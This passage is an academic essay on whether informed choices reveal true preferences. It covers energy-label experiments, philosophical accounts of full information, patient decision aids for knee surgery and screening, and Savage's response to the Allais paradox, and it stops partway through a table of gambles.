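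One screen explained that eight years of light would cost $56 with incandescent bulbs and $16 with a fluorescent one, including bulbs and electricity. Participants then had to type in the difference, which 64% got right on the first attempt and 89% after further prompts. A control group instead read about the number of light bulbs in the country and sales trends.

The cost information raised the average premium people would pay for the fluorescent bulb by $2.30. When both packages cost the same, it raised the fluorescent bulb's share of choices by 12 percentage points, to about 77%. The cost information had a similar effect on participants who also read about the bulb's drawbacks, its mercury content and slow warm-up, which makes it less likely that people were simply trying to please the experimenters.

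Allcott and Taubinsky treat the information as a "pure nudge", meaning that it removes ignorance and inattention and has no other effect. If so, the $2.30 measures the average mistake people had been making. They describe this assumption as perhaps the greatest weakness of their approach. When they later asked how much electricity the fluorescent bulb would save, only about 30% of those who had read the screen gave the right answer. These people had raised their offers by about a third more than the group as a whole, so the average probably understates the effect of full understanding.

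The information may also have worked by directing attention. Someone can know that electricity costs money and not think of it when buying a bulb. A reminder could then change her choice without teaching her anything new, and perhaps without changing what she wants. Estimates of the savings became less scattered, so the experiment did change some people's beliefs, but Allcott and Taubinsky could not measure how much of the effect came from beliefs and how much from attention.

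Setting mattered as well. Giving shoppers information in large home-improvement stores had no statistically significant effect on which bulbs they bought, and the estimated upper limit was around 5 percentage points. The stores may already have displayed some of the information, or shoppers may have had too much else to look at. Anyone who defines true preferences as informed ones has to say whether choices made in a busy shop or on a quiet screen reveal them better.

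Allcott and Taubinsky used the first experiment to judge a ban on incandescent bulbs. They treated the choices people made after reading the facts as their true preferences, and calculated that a ban would cost consumers 44 cents per package on average. The ban would help some people who had overlooked the savings, but it would hurt those who strongly preferred incandescents even when informed.

Yet many participants were almost indifferent between the two packages after reading that one would save them $40. Perhaps they expected to break the bulb early, or still gave too little weight to savings that would arrive a few cents at a time. When Allcott and Taubinsky assumed instead that many of these people were still undervaluing the fluorescent bulb, the estimated effect of the ban became a gain of $1.22 per package. The two calculations use the same choices but different assumptions about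 whether people who have read the facts can still be mistaken.

### The fully informed self

The economist John Harsanyi defended a criterion that would justify this method. In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982), he distinguished between manifest and true preferences. A person's manifest preferences are those she shows in her behaviour, which may rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. Her true preferences are those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with great care and was in a state of mind suited to rational choice. The definition therefore covers much of what a pharmacist has besides factual knowledge.

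The philosopher David Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives an example of why one might look beyond actual desires. A woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, but marrying him would not benefit her because, unknown to her, they are incompatible and the marriage would be unhappy.

*Utility, informed preference, or happiness* goes further and argues that Harsanyi's reasons for favoring informed over actual preferences are really reasons to care about happiness. The marriage example seems to depend on how unhappy the woman would be. But informed people can want things other than their own happiness. Fanciullo, in *On Sense and Preference*, points out that someone may prefer to suffer a harm in another person's place without being irrational. Satisfying that preference need not make him better off, so what an informed person wants can differ from what is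 good for him. This is a reason not to measure welfare by informed preferences, but it doesn't settle whether those preferences are what people really want.

In 1979 the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a more psychological test, which he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person who has a desire repeatedly pictures the facts relevant to it, as vividly as possible and at the right moments. Nobody praises, blames or offers moral advice. If the desire survives, Brandt counts it as rational, whatever it is for.

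Suppose a woman likes Bayer because her mother used to give it to her when she was ill, though she knows the store brand contains the same drug. Brandt would call her fondness for Bayer irrational if repeatedly picturing the two identical molecules made it fade, and rational if it lasted. Neither result would show that she had been wrong about anything. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* makes the related objection that Brandt confuses conditioning with reasoning. On this view, his test may distinguish healthy from unhealthy desires, but not rational from irrational ones.

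Peter Railton, another philosopher, treats the fully informed self as an adviser. On his view, as Shemmer (2011) summarises it in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, something is good for me if my fully informed self, considering my situation, would want me to want it. In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. He doesn't know he is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids.

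The purchases that Bronnenberg and colleagues studied show what informed people choose for themselves, which may not be what they would recommend to their uninformed selves. A fully informed shopper has no use for an ingredients label because she already knows what it says, but she would want her uninformed self to read it. The placebo effect is a more serious example. A pharmacist buys store-brand aspirin for herself because the Bayer name gives her no extra relief. If she knew that the name gave her uninformed self $5 worth of relief for $4.30, she might want that self to keep buying Bayer.

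Shemmer limits what such an adviser can recommend. The adviser cannot want me to want something it would be irrational for me to want, so I must be able to come to want it rationally. Her recommendations therefore depend on what information she could reliably convey. In the placebo case, she could not explain why Bayer is worth the money without destroying the faith that makes it so. On Shemmer's view, it is doubtful that the adviser could recommend Bayer at all.

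### One judge and many lives

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the whole approach is unworkable. To compare entire lives, a fully informed adviser would have to live every life open to the person, because some facts about a life, such as what it is like to be a parent, may be impossible to grasp without living it.

*Against utilitarianism*, an outline of Sobel's argument and the replies to it, describes two ways the adviser might do this. She could live the lives one after another and remember them all, but then their order would matter. A former film star cannot experience village life as someone who has never left the village does, and she might rank the two lives differently if she had lived in the village first. Or the adviser could forget each life before starting the next. Earlier lives would then not affect how she experienced later ones, but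 her judgements at different times might conflict, and it is unclear which should count.

Connie Rosati raised a similar problem in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, which Norlin (1995) reviewed. Choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream does not change a person's tastes, but choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of "resolute obtuseness" does, since each choice develops some sensibilities and stifles others. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that she had no character of her own on which to base a preference. Norlin thinks Rosati shows that such a person is hard to imagine, but does not prove that she is impossible.

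Even if the adviser could exist, her advice may not matter to the person who receives it. In Norlin's account of Rosati's example, a woman freely tells her friends about their faults. Her adviser needs empathy to understand how much this hurts them, and that empathy may lead the adviser to want her to be gentler. The woman has little empathy and may not care what the adviser wants. Rosati compares her to someone who hates chocolate and has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of himself would want it.

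This objection challenges the criterion directly, because a true preference is supposed to be the person's own. According to *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, the intuition behind theories of this kind is that the goals we use to judge someone's life must not be completely alien to that person. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers a related argument of Rosati's by treating a person's ideals as part of what motivates her. This reply helps only if the blunt woman already wishes she were kinder, since that wish gives her a reason of her own to listen to her adviser.

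Other defenders ask less of the adviser. *Against utilitarianism* rejects the premise that she must never err, since no way of making moral decisions could meet that standard. According to the outline, Stephen Campbell would accept a ranking of lives that is accurate but imprecise, and Anton Tupa thinks an adviser could assess a life from facts about it without taking up its point of view. Mark Murphy suggests that a more modest information requirement might avoid Sobel's and Rosati's objections altogether. These replies seem good enough for most everyday choices. Even if some pairs of lives have no definite ranking, shoppers can still be right or wrong about aspirin, and they can learn what is in a tablet without living another life.

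### Which facts count

Norlin suggests replacing full information with everything a person is capable of knowing. Rosati herself writes of "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is calm and aware of the available information. Such limits make the adviser much more like the woman she advises, and like a pharmacist. But learning even a few accessible facts can change a person without correcting her.

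A shopper who keeps picturing the metal fragments, for example, may come to dread every store-brand pill, however rare the contamination was. Harsanyi would want her to weigh the danger by its probability, which should reduce the dread. Brandt would have her picture the probability vividly too, but a sliver of metal is much easier to picture than one chance in several million. She could then choose national brands because of a true fact, yet be further from a sensible decision than when she started.

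One could count only facts about the options and their consequences. This rule would exclude the news of a brother's death that puts a man off gin. But it would include the chemical facts that weaken the woman's fondness for the aspirin her mother gave her, because they are about the pills, even though she already knew them.

An investigator would have to know what she believed before the exposure to tell whether she learned something or simply changed. The criterion of informed choice omits those earlier beliefs and depends only on the preference she ends up with. The quiz in the pharmacists study partly fills this gap. Shoppers who named every ingredient and were sure that store brands were just as safe still bought national brands about 13% of the time. A few may have found the cheaper pills sold out, and others may have bought out of habit. But if further vivid exposure to the ingredients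 made the rest switch, it would probably have changed what they liked, since they had no false belief about the ingredients to correct.

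## Matching choices to stated values: medical decisions

Two people who know the same facts about an operation may sensibly choose differently, so a patient with a worn-out knee can't simply copy a well-informed stranger's choice. Researchers who study such decisions therefore tend to ask patients what matters to them and check whether the choice fits those stated values. Their main tool is the patient decision aid. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical trials, defines these aids in its summary *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions* as pamphlets, videos or websites that state the decision, describe the benefits and harms of each option, and help people work out which of those matter most to them. Many aids give the odds of each outcome and ask patients to rate its importance.

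### A trial on knee replacement

Stacey, Hawker and colleagues (2014), in *Decision aid for patients considering total knee arthroplasty with preference report*, tested a decision aid at a Canadian clinic on 142 patients with arthritis bad enough for a surgeon to consider replacing the knee. Half received a 50-minute video and a booklet covering surgery, painkillers, injections and lifestyle changes. These materials gave the chances of benefit and harm and included clips of patients describing their experiences. The other half received only the hospital's usual booklet on preparing for surgery and recovering from it.

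Both groups then answered four factual questions, such as how many people have less pain after the operation. They also rated the importance of six things, including relieving pain and avoiding surgery, from 1 to 10. Stacey and colleagues counted a decision as good if the patient answered at least three of the four questions correctly (the cutoff was 66%) and the treatment matched the ratings. By that standard, 56% of the patients with the aid made good decisions, compared with 25% of the others.

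The aid had no clear effect on what patients did. A year later, 80% of patients with the aid and 71% of those without it had had surgery, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But average test scores were 71% with the aid and 47% without it. A combined score like this one can rise because patients know more, even if they choose the same treatment for the same reasons. Something similar happened in a Spanish trial on breast screening, *Effect of information about the benefits and harms of mammography*. Only one woman in 197 made an informed choice after reading a standard leaflet, compared with one in four after using a decision aid, but attitudes and intentions were similar in both groups.

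### How a score decides what fits

To judge whether a treatment matched a patient's ratings, Stacey and colleagues put three of the ratings into a formula:

*S* = −0.3384 + 0.3869 × (relieve pain) − 0.6111 × (avoid surgery) + 0.1933 × (return to usual activities).

They converted *S* into a predicted probability of surgery, 1/(1 + e^−*S*), and counted surgery as matching a patient's values if that probability was above one half.

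Suppose a man rates pain relief at 8, avoiding surgery at 7 and returning to his activities at 8. Then

*S* = −0.3384 + 3.0952 − 4.2777 + 1.5464 = 0.0255,

and the probability is 51%. If he has the operation, he has acted on his values, and if he declines it, he has not. Had the researchers required a probability of 60% before saying that surgery suited someone, both verdicts would be reversed. They would also be reversed under the original rule if he had rated avoiding surgery at 8 instead of 7, because the probability would then be 36%.

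The weights in such a formula come from data on other people. Sepucha, Stacey and colleagues (2011) fitted a similar formula to 382 American patients, 235 of whom had had a joint replaced, in *Decision quality instrument for treatment of hip and knee osteoarthritis*. The weights are those that best predict which patients had surgery, so a treatment "matches" someone's values when most people with similar ratings had it. If surgeons had talked many reluctant patients into operations, the formula would count surgery as a match for reluctant people. Local habits also affect the result. If the odds of surgery were half as high for patients with any given ratings, the man's probability would fall from 51% to 34%, even though his wishes had not changed. Sepucha and colleagues acknowledge that individuals may weigh their goals differently from the group.

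They did find signs that the score measures something real. Patients whose treatment matched their goals were more confident in their decision, and 68% of them said they would definitely make it again, compared with 52% of the others. But the patients rated their goals about a year after deciding, and some may have adjusted their ratings to fit the treatment they had.

Other researchers skip the regression and divide a scale at a chosen point. The protocol for an Italian trial, *Personalised informed choice on evidence and controversy on mammography screening*, scores attitudes to breast screening from 6 to 30 and counts anything below 24 as negative. A woman who rates five of the six items 4 out of 5 and the last one 3 scores 23, so her attitude counts as negative. If she knows the facts and plans to attend, the trial will record her choice as uninformed because it conflicts with that attitude.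 With a cut-off at the midpoint of 18, the same choice would count as informed.

Cut-offs matter most for people with mixed feelings. In *A targeted decision aid for the elderly*, 43 people sorted cards for and against bowel cancer screening. All 23 with scores of +5 or more wanted screening, and all 8 with scores of −3 or less did not. Of the 12 in between, 3 wanted it and 9 didn't. If the researchers had counted those 12 scores as favouring screening, 34 of the 43 people would have had preferences that matched their values. If they had counted them as opposing it, the number would have been 40.

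Sprosen, Re and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing and Measuring Informed Choice in Health Care*, looked at 16 systematic reviews and found no consensus among researchers on how to define or measure informed choice. One of those reviews had identified 72 measures of whether decisions fit patients' values.

### The results of 209 trials

*Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), a Cochrane review of 209 trials with 107,698 participants, provides the largest body of evidence. People who used an aid were 1.75 times as likely as those receiving usual care to make an informed choice that matched their values. Knowledge rose by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale, and indecision about personal values fell by 7.9 points. The evidence on knowledge is strong, but Cochrane has only moderate confidence in the result on matching values because only 21 of the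 trials measured it.

Decision regret did not differ between the groups in the 22 trials that measured it. Researchers usually assess regret by asking people later whether they would make the same choice again. One might expect fewer patients to regret their choice if many more were getting what they really wanted. Perhaps most people come to accept whatever they chose, or perhaps regret takes longer to appear. Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues (2021), in *Clarifying Values*, mention one trial in which an exercise about values reduced regret, but only after a year. Either way, a lack of regret is weak evidence that a choice served the values a patient had when making it.

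A recent Danish trial had less encouraging results than the Cochrane average. Pedersen, Lindberg-Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of an in-consult patient decision aid on decisional quality and involvement*, randomly assigned 20 surgeons either to go through a decision aid with their patients or to hold their usual consultations. Among 581 patients with severe hip or knee arthritis, 43% of those with the aid and 44% of the others were well informed and received the treatment they preferred. But surgeons using the aid scheduled 65% of their patients for surgery, compared with 87% in the other group. By six months, 79% and 88% had had surgery, a smaller difference that could have been due to chance.

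The gap in scheduled operations is hard to interpret. In both groups, 58% of patients passed the knowledge test, so the facts on the test do not seem to explain it. Patients may have learned something the test did not cover, such as what exercise can achieve, or the conversation may have made surgery less appealing to them. The surgeons also recruited their own patients, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Pedersen and colleagues measured fit by asking patients a week later which treatment they preferred. A patient whose surgeon had talked him out of an operation would therefore count as a match if he was still persuaded.

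### When the values move too

Fit with stated values works well when a patient has a firm aim but lacks a fact, like the man with the petrol. A patient might care most about walking without pain but refuse surgery because he thinks it seldom helps. In Sepucha and colleagues' questionnaire, the correct answer is that more than 75 in 100 people have less pain when walking after surgery. Once he learns this, surgery fits the aim he already had.

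The criterion works less well when the aid changes the ratings. Suppose two women each rate pain relief and usual activities at 8 and avoiding surgery at 9, and decline the operation. One believes that 20 in 100 patients suffer serious complications, such as life-threatening blood clots, and learns from the aid that fewer than 5 in 100 do. The other already knew the true figure, but the cheerful patients in the video make her mind the thought of an operation less. Both now rate avoiding surgery at 5 and accept the operation. Stacey and colleagues' formula gives the same results for both women.

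| | Rating for avoiding surgery | Predicted probability of surgery | Choice | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the aid | 9 | 23% | Declines | Yes |
| After the aid | 5 | 78% | Accepts | Yes |

The first woman corrected a belief, whereas the second seems to have changed what she wants. One could also say that the video taught the second woman what an operation is like. The match score can't distinguish between these two kinds of change, and it rates each woman's refusal as highly as her later consent.

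The wish to avoid surgery is largely a derived preference, so patients' ratings of it change when their beliefs about surgery change. Asking patients how much they mind pain, disability or a risk of death would come closer to their basic preferences.

### How far asking shapes the answer

Even those deeper values may depend on how someone asks about them. Ye, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Structuring healthcare advance directives*, gave 179 Chinese patients with advanced cancer different versions of a form about their future care. When the form had life extension already ticked as the general goal, 66% of patients chose it, compared with 33% when comfort was already ticked. Ye and colleagues conclude that the patients had no deep-seated preferences.

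That conclusion seems too strong. A third of the patients given the comfort version still chose life extension. The researchers had told everyone that the answers would not affect their treatment, so patients had little reason to cross out a tick. But a goal that a pre-ticked answer can change for many patients is an unreliable standard for judging their later choices.

Different exercises for drawing out people's values can also produce different answers. Witteman and colleagues describe a 2013 trial on prostate screening in which some men chose between imaginary tests and others rated and ranked the tests' features. The imaginary choices made men slightly less likely to call the risk of dying the most important feature, while rating and ranking made them more likely to do so. Neither exercise changed how many men intended to be screened, so the values they stated may have had little to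 do with their intentions.

Across the trials Witteman and colleagues pooled, such exercises cut the share of choices that conflicted with stated values by 4 percentage points. The most successful were calculators that take a person's ratings and show which option best fits those ratings. Researchers then check whether people choose the option that fits their ratings, which is nearly the same as checking whether they followed the calculator's advice. Witteman and colleagues accept that this similarity may explain the calculators' advantage.

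Some designers set out to help patients form preferences. *Development of a patient decision aid* describes an aid for a slow-growing skin cancer. Its designers first asked patients to rank statements such as "I want to avoid surgery." Patients found this confusing, so the designers replaced the survey with stories about imaginary patients, which they intended readers to use to form their preferences.

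Defenders of decision aids can reply that clarifying a value is different from creating one. *(Re)Conceptualising 'good' proxy decision-making for research* holds that a person's values are fairly stable and that she recognises them as her own, while her preferences among particular options take shape as she learns about them. If so, an aid could help a patient form a preference for or against an operation from values she already had.

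This reply is right about broad values, since most people know they dislike pain before they watch a video about it. But the choice usually depends on how much of one good thing a person would give up for another, and broad values don't settle that. In *Recognizing difficult trade-offs*, a survey of about 800 patients in family practices, the median rating was 10 out of 10 both for living as long as possible and for being comfortable and suffering as little as possible. Someone who gives both a 10 has not said whether she would want a treatment that offered extra months of life but caused severe pain. If she first works that out while using a decision aid, the aid may well influence her answer.

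### What a trial would have to measure

Witteman and colleagues note that trials have generally asked about values after giving people the facts. A German trial of a decision aid for breast screening also asked beforehand. In *Does a decision aid improve informed choice in mammography screening?*, Reder and Kolip (2017) recorded 50-year-old women's attitudes two weeks before the aid, just after it and three months later. Just after using the aid, 61.5% of women made an informed choice, compared with 28.9% of those who received only the standard brochure. On a scale from −8 to +8, the average attitude in the aid group fell from 3.39 at the start to 2.84 three months later, but barely changed in the other group. About 62% of each group reported attending the screening programme.

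Fewer than half of the women answered the last questionnaire, so those averages may partly reflect who dropped out. The scale also mixes values with beliefs, because the women rated whether screening was important, pleasant, a good thing and beneficial. A woman who learned that screening saves fewer lives than she had thought would rate it as less beneficial, even if she cared just as much about staying alive. Recording attitudes early is therefore not enough if those attitudes include beliefs about the treatment.

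In a better trial, researchers would ask patients about outcomes with stated odds before telling them the real odds, much as the investigator did with the husband's imaginary lotteries. They might ask the two women considering knee surgery what risk of serious complications each would accept for a good chance of walking without pain. Say the first would accept up to 10%. She declines surgery because she believes the risk is 20%, and accepts when she learns it is below 5%. Her limit was 10% throughout, so the new fact explains her new choice. The second woman's limit rises from 2% before the video to 10% after it, while her beliefs about the risk stay the same, so the video must have changed her limit.

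The trial would still have to establish whether the second woman had held her new limit all along without realising it. Researchers could give similar groups of patients the same facts but different exercises, and ask about their limits again some weeks later. If the exercises uncover limits that patients already had, the groups should end up with much the same answers and stick to them. If the groups diverge, the exercises must have helped to produce the answers. Agreement would be less conclusive, since every exercise might push people the same way. The early questions could also lead patients to settle on a limit, so the trial would need another group that answered only at the end. Some patients may have had no limit before anyone asked, so there would be no earlier value for their choice to match.

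## Reversing a choice after an argument: Savage and Allais

A patient who has never weighed extra months of life against pain may still accept general principles for making decisions. The criterion of consistency with accepted principles counts a choice as a mistake if the person would revise it after seeing that it violates a principle she accepts. Leonard Savage, the statistician who tried to infer people's beliefs from their bets, once revised one of his own choices for this reason.

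In May 1952 Savage presented his theory at a conference in Paris. During a lunch break the economist Maurice Allais asked him to imagine two choices, one between Gambles 1 and 2 and the other between Gambles 3 and 4. *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2020) gives the version with dollar prizes that Savage later published.

| | Chance of $2,500,000 | Chance of $500,000 | Chance of nothing |
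|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Gamble 2 | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| Gamble 3 | 0 | 11% | 89% |
| Gamble 4 | 10% | 0 | 90% |

Savage preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, as many people do. He later explained why this seems natural. When a large fortune is certain, the chance of a much larger one does not seem worth even a small risk of getting nothing. Gambles 3 and 4 offer nearly equal chances of winning, so people choose the larger prize.

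Yet nobody who maximises expected utility can make both choices. Let nothing be worth 0, $500,000 be worth *u* and $2,500,000 be worth *v*. Someone who prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 must have

*u* > 0.10*v* + 0.89*u*, and therefore 0.11*u* > 0.10*v*.

Someone who prefers Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 must have 0.10*v* > 0.11*u*, which is the exact opposite.

### The sure-thing principle

Savage traced the conflict to a rule he called the sure-thing principle. In his example, a businessman is considering buying a property shortly before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would. Savage concludes that the businessman should buy without waiting for the result. The principle also applies when two options are equally good if some event happens. A person should then choose whichever she would prefer if the event does not happen.

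To apply this to Allais's gambles, Savage imagined a lottery with 100 tickets, each with the same chance of coming up.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

If one of tickets 12 to 100 comes up, Gambles 1 and 2 pay the same as each other, and so do Gambles 3 and 4. By the sure-thing principle, those tickets should not affect either choice. On tickets 1 to 11, Gamble 3 is identical to Gamble 1, and Gamble 4 is identical to Gamble 2. Anyone who accepts the principle and prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 should therefore prefer Gamble 3 to Gamble 4.

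Savage asked himself whether he would give up a certain $500,000 for a 10-to-1 chance of winning $2,500,000, and found that he would not. He therefore kept his preference for Gamble 1 and switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. "I have corrected an error," he wrote, although he still felt drawn to his original choices.

### Looking for the error

Savage's reversal does not fit easily under either belief correction or goal change. He had learned nothing new about the gambles, because Allais had already told him every prize and probability, and the ticket table only rearranged this information. Unlike a shopper who thinks that Bayer aspirin works better, he had no false belief about what he would get. There is also no sign that he came to care more or less about money. He thought he was finding out what he preferred by consulting his "purely personal taste", although one could say that he became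 less willing to take a risk in the second pair.

Savage admitted that preferences, being subjective, cannot be wrong in the ordinary sense, but he thought they could be wrong in a subtler one. His example was a man buying a car for $2,134.56 who wants to add a radio. The radio would bring the bill to $2,228.41, and the difference seems trifling to him. Then he reflects that if he already owned the car, he would never spend $93.85 on a radio for it, and he decides that he was wrong to want one.

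Dietrich and colleagues suggest that the same psychological effect occurs in both cases. A difference looks smaller beside a large amount than beside nothing. The price of the radio seems small when added to the price of a car, and a rise from 89% to 90% in the chance of getting nothing seems much smaller than a rise from 0 to 1%. Savage took the comparison with zero to be correct in both cases, but he did not say why. Someone could equally think that people worry too much about small amounts when they consider them in isolation.

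An ordinary slip is easier to identify. If a woman adds 11,866 to 14,977 and gets 26,853, she is out by ten by her own rules of arithmetic. Dietrich and colleagues looked for a comparable slip in Savage's first reaction to Gambles 3 and 4 and did not find one. He had not misread the odds or acted against his better judgement. Nor had he reasoned badly, because his preference was an immediate reaction. At most, he had failed to consider what he would want if one of the first 11 tickets came up, and that omission does not show that his first preference was wrong.

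They also reconstruct how he changed his mind. Looking at the ticket table, he found that he preferred Gamble 3 if one of the first 11 tickets came up and was indifferent if any other ticket did. From this he inferred that he preferred Gamble 3 overall. But he already preferred Gamble 4, so he now had two contradictory preferences. According to the philosopher John Broome, whose theory of reasoning they use, reasoning can give a person a new attitude but cannot remove an old one, so one of the two preferences had to fade by itself.

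Savage's preference for Gamble 4 faded, and his new preference for Gamble 3 remained. Dietrich and colleagues attribute this to his approval of the ticket table, which sets out gambles in the way his own theory does. Someone who knew nothing of the theory might follow every step of the argument and lose her new preference for Gamble 3 instead. Or she might switch to Gamble 3 and switch back when she next saw the percentages.

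She could also restore consistency by keeping Gamble 4 and switching from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* points out that expected utility theory permits either pair and favours neither. By refusing to swap a certain $500,000 for ten chances in eleven of $2,500,000, Savage implied that *v* is less than 1.1 times *u*. The additional $2 million would then be worth less than a tenth as much to him as the first $500,000. Someone who found that absurd would have a reason to switch to Gamble 2 instead.

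### Dropping the principle instead

The economist Itzhak Gilboa has turned Savage's experience into a general test. He defines a way of behaving as rational for a person if she does not wish to change it after hearing the analysis explained. If people do wish to change, Gilboa thinks economists may reasonably "preach" their theory to help them make choices that are better by their own standards.

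However, a person who sees that her choice conflicts with a principle can give up the principle. She may have accepted it because it sounded sensible in the abstract, and Allais's gambles may be the first case that makes her doubt it. Savage recognised this, and wrote that someone in his position had to decide by reflection whether to keep the first impression or accept what the theory implied. The criterion of consistency with accepted principles can therefore give an answer only after the person has decided which principles to keep.

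In 1968 K. R. MacCrimmon held free-form discussions with people about several principles of decision theory. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) cite this in *Reconsidering mistakes* among the early work suggesting that people find transitivity compelling and want to correct choices that break it. Transitivity is the rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. Bayle and colleagues add that these early studies used few participants, offered weak rewards or none, and often let the experimenter steer the discussion.

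In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people a version of Allais's problem, and 59% made the same choices Savage had made at lunch. Those people then read an argument for the sure-thing principle by a fictional "Dr S". The others, who had taken the safer gamble both times, read a defence of Allais's pattern by a fictional "Dr A". Most people in both groups kept their original choices, and Dr A's argument was slightly more persuasive. The sample was too small to show which argument is stronger, and no real money was at stake. Five years later Tversky and Daniel Kahneman nonetheless wrote that people normally correct such inconsistencies once they notice them.

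Economists at the University of Osnabrück later repeated the experiment with 147 people and real prizes, displaying the gambles as numbered tickets, much as Savage had. Before reading any argument, 60 people broke the sure-thing principle, about equally often in Allais's direction and in the opposite one. After reading Savage's argument, 32 of those 60 switched to following the principle. Of the 87 who had followed it from the start, 31 switched to Allais's pattern after reading an argument for that pattern. By the end, 61 people were breaking the principle, 50 of them in Allais's direction.

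Savage's argument persuaded 53% of its readers and Allais's persuaded 36%, but more people read Allais's. Participants do not seem to have been simply obeying the experimenter, since in a related experiment people who read both arguments switched about as often as those who read one. The results are still a problem for Gilboa's test, because if many people will give up a choice after hearing a decent argument against it, whether the choice counts as a mistake may depend on which argument they happen to hear.

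### Letting people choose the rules first

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tried to avoid this problem by having people choose the principles. They count a violation of a principle as a mistake if the person would not maintain it after understanding the full implications of the principle and of her choices. Their three-stage laboratory experiment had 110 participants.

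First, participants saw simple rules, with coloured circles standing for gambles, and said whether they wanted each rule to choose for them. For example, if a participant accepted transitivity and chose A over B and B over C, the computer might later choose A over C for her. This could affect her earnings, so she had a reason to accept only rules she liked. Next, she made a series of choices between gambles, some of which let her break the rules. Finally, she saw each conflict between a rule she had accepted and a choice she had made. She could change the choice, drop the rule, do some of each or leave the conflict as it was.

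The experiment covered six rules, including transitivity. Under independence of irrelevant alternatives, a diner who picks fish from a menu of fish, chicken and beef should not switch to chicken because the beef has run out. Dominance requires people to take a gamble that offers a better chance of a good prize and is no worse in any other respect. Consistency requires people to give the same answer when they face the same choice again. Independence requires someone who prefers one gamble to another to keep that preference when each becomes part of a larger gamble and the two larger gambles are otherwise identical.

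Branch independence is the rule closest to Savage's case. If two gambles share a part, changing that part in the same way in both should not change which gamble a person prefers. In Allais's problem the shared part is tickets 12 to 100, which pay $500,000 in the first pair of gambles and nothing in the second.

Participants accepted these rules about 85% of the time. To check that they weren't accepting every rule they saw, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered a reversed version of each one. The reverse of transitivity, for instance, would have the computer pick C over A. Participants accepted the reversed rules only about 10% of the time.

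Accepting a rule did not make people better at following it. When they saw that their choices between gambles conflicted with a rule they had accepted, they changed the choices to fit the rule in 47% of cases and dropped the rule in 13%. Nielsen and Rehbeck treat the original choices in the 47% as mistakes by the participants' own standards, but do not claim that violations of these rules are mistakes in general.

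In just over a third of cases, people left the conflict unresolved, still saying that they wanted to follow the rule while continuing to break it. They may not have understood the conflict, or may not have minded it. Either way, the criterion cannot classify them, because they have not decided whether to give up the choice or the principle.

It is also unclear how carefully people thought about their revisions. Nielsen and Rehbeck ran a shorter online experiment on independence alone, which included a test of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. People who did worse on the puzzles were more likely to bring their gambles into line with the rule, and those who made this change decided very quickly. They may have felt strongly about the rule, but they may also have been quick to defer to it.

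### Which rules people go back to

Bayle and colleagues reran the analysis on the original data and got the same overall figures, then checked whether the result held for each rule separately. The original analysis had pooled the six rules, although four sets of choices tested dominance and only one tested branch independence. It had also treated several decisions by the same person as if they came from different people.

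They compared ordinary rules with reversed ones. When participants resolved a conflict, they kept the rule and changed their choice of gamble in 79% of cases if the rule was ordinary and 36% if it was reversed. This gap is the main evidence that people return to the ordinary rules because they find them convincing, not merely because they already agreed to them. When Bayle and colleagues corrected the statistics and examined the rules one at a time, only transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives showed a clear gap.

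There was no sign of a gap for independence. In the original online experiment, people changed 31% of the relevant choices to fit the rule, and the figure was also 31% for its reverse. The result for branch independence is less certain. There is a gap under the original statistical method but not under the corrected one, and either way, a single pair of choices is weak evidence about the rule that Savage broke.

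Bayle and colleagues also ran a new online experiment on independence of irrelevant alternatives with 451 Americans. This time 78% accepted the rule, but 51% accepted its reverse, so many participants may not have been reading closely. People who had accepted and then broken the ordinary rule corrected 21% of their violations on average, against 7% for the reversed rule. The effect was therefore real, but people left most of their violations uncorrected, even though the rule is simple.

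Bayle and colleagues suggest two reasons why people go back to some rules but not others. Violations of independence may reflect a considered rejection of the rule, as Allais would have expected, and people may fail to recognise violations of the harder rules. Independence, branch independence and dominance all involve gambles within gambles, whereas transitivity is easy to grasp. Choices that reflect a rejection of the rule are not mistakes, but people who cannot see the conflict are making a mistake and might still revise their choices after a better explanation. Complexity can't fully explain the pattern, because consistency is perhaps the simplest rule and showed no clear effect either. However, so few people accepted its reverse that the comparison has little statistical power.

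### Deliberate violations

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, changed the design and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They suspected that the earlier experiment had made the rules look better than they are by showing them beside silly, reversed ones, so they left out the reversed rules. They also replaced the term "decision rule", which might sound like something one ought to obey, with "choice assistant".

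Their gambles gave people a reason to break the rules. In one pair, a random draw decides which column of prizes applies.

| Chance of each column | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Gamble B | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

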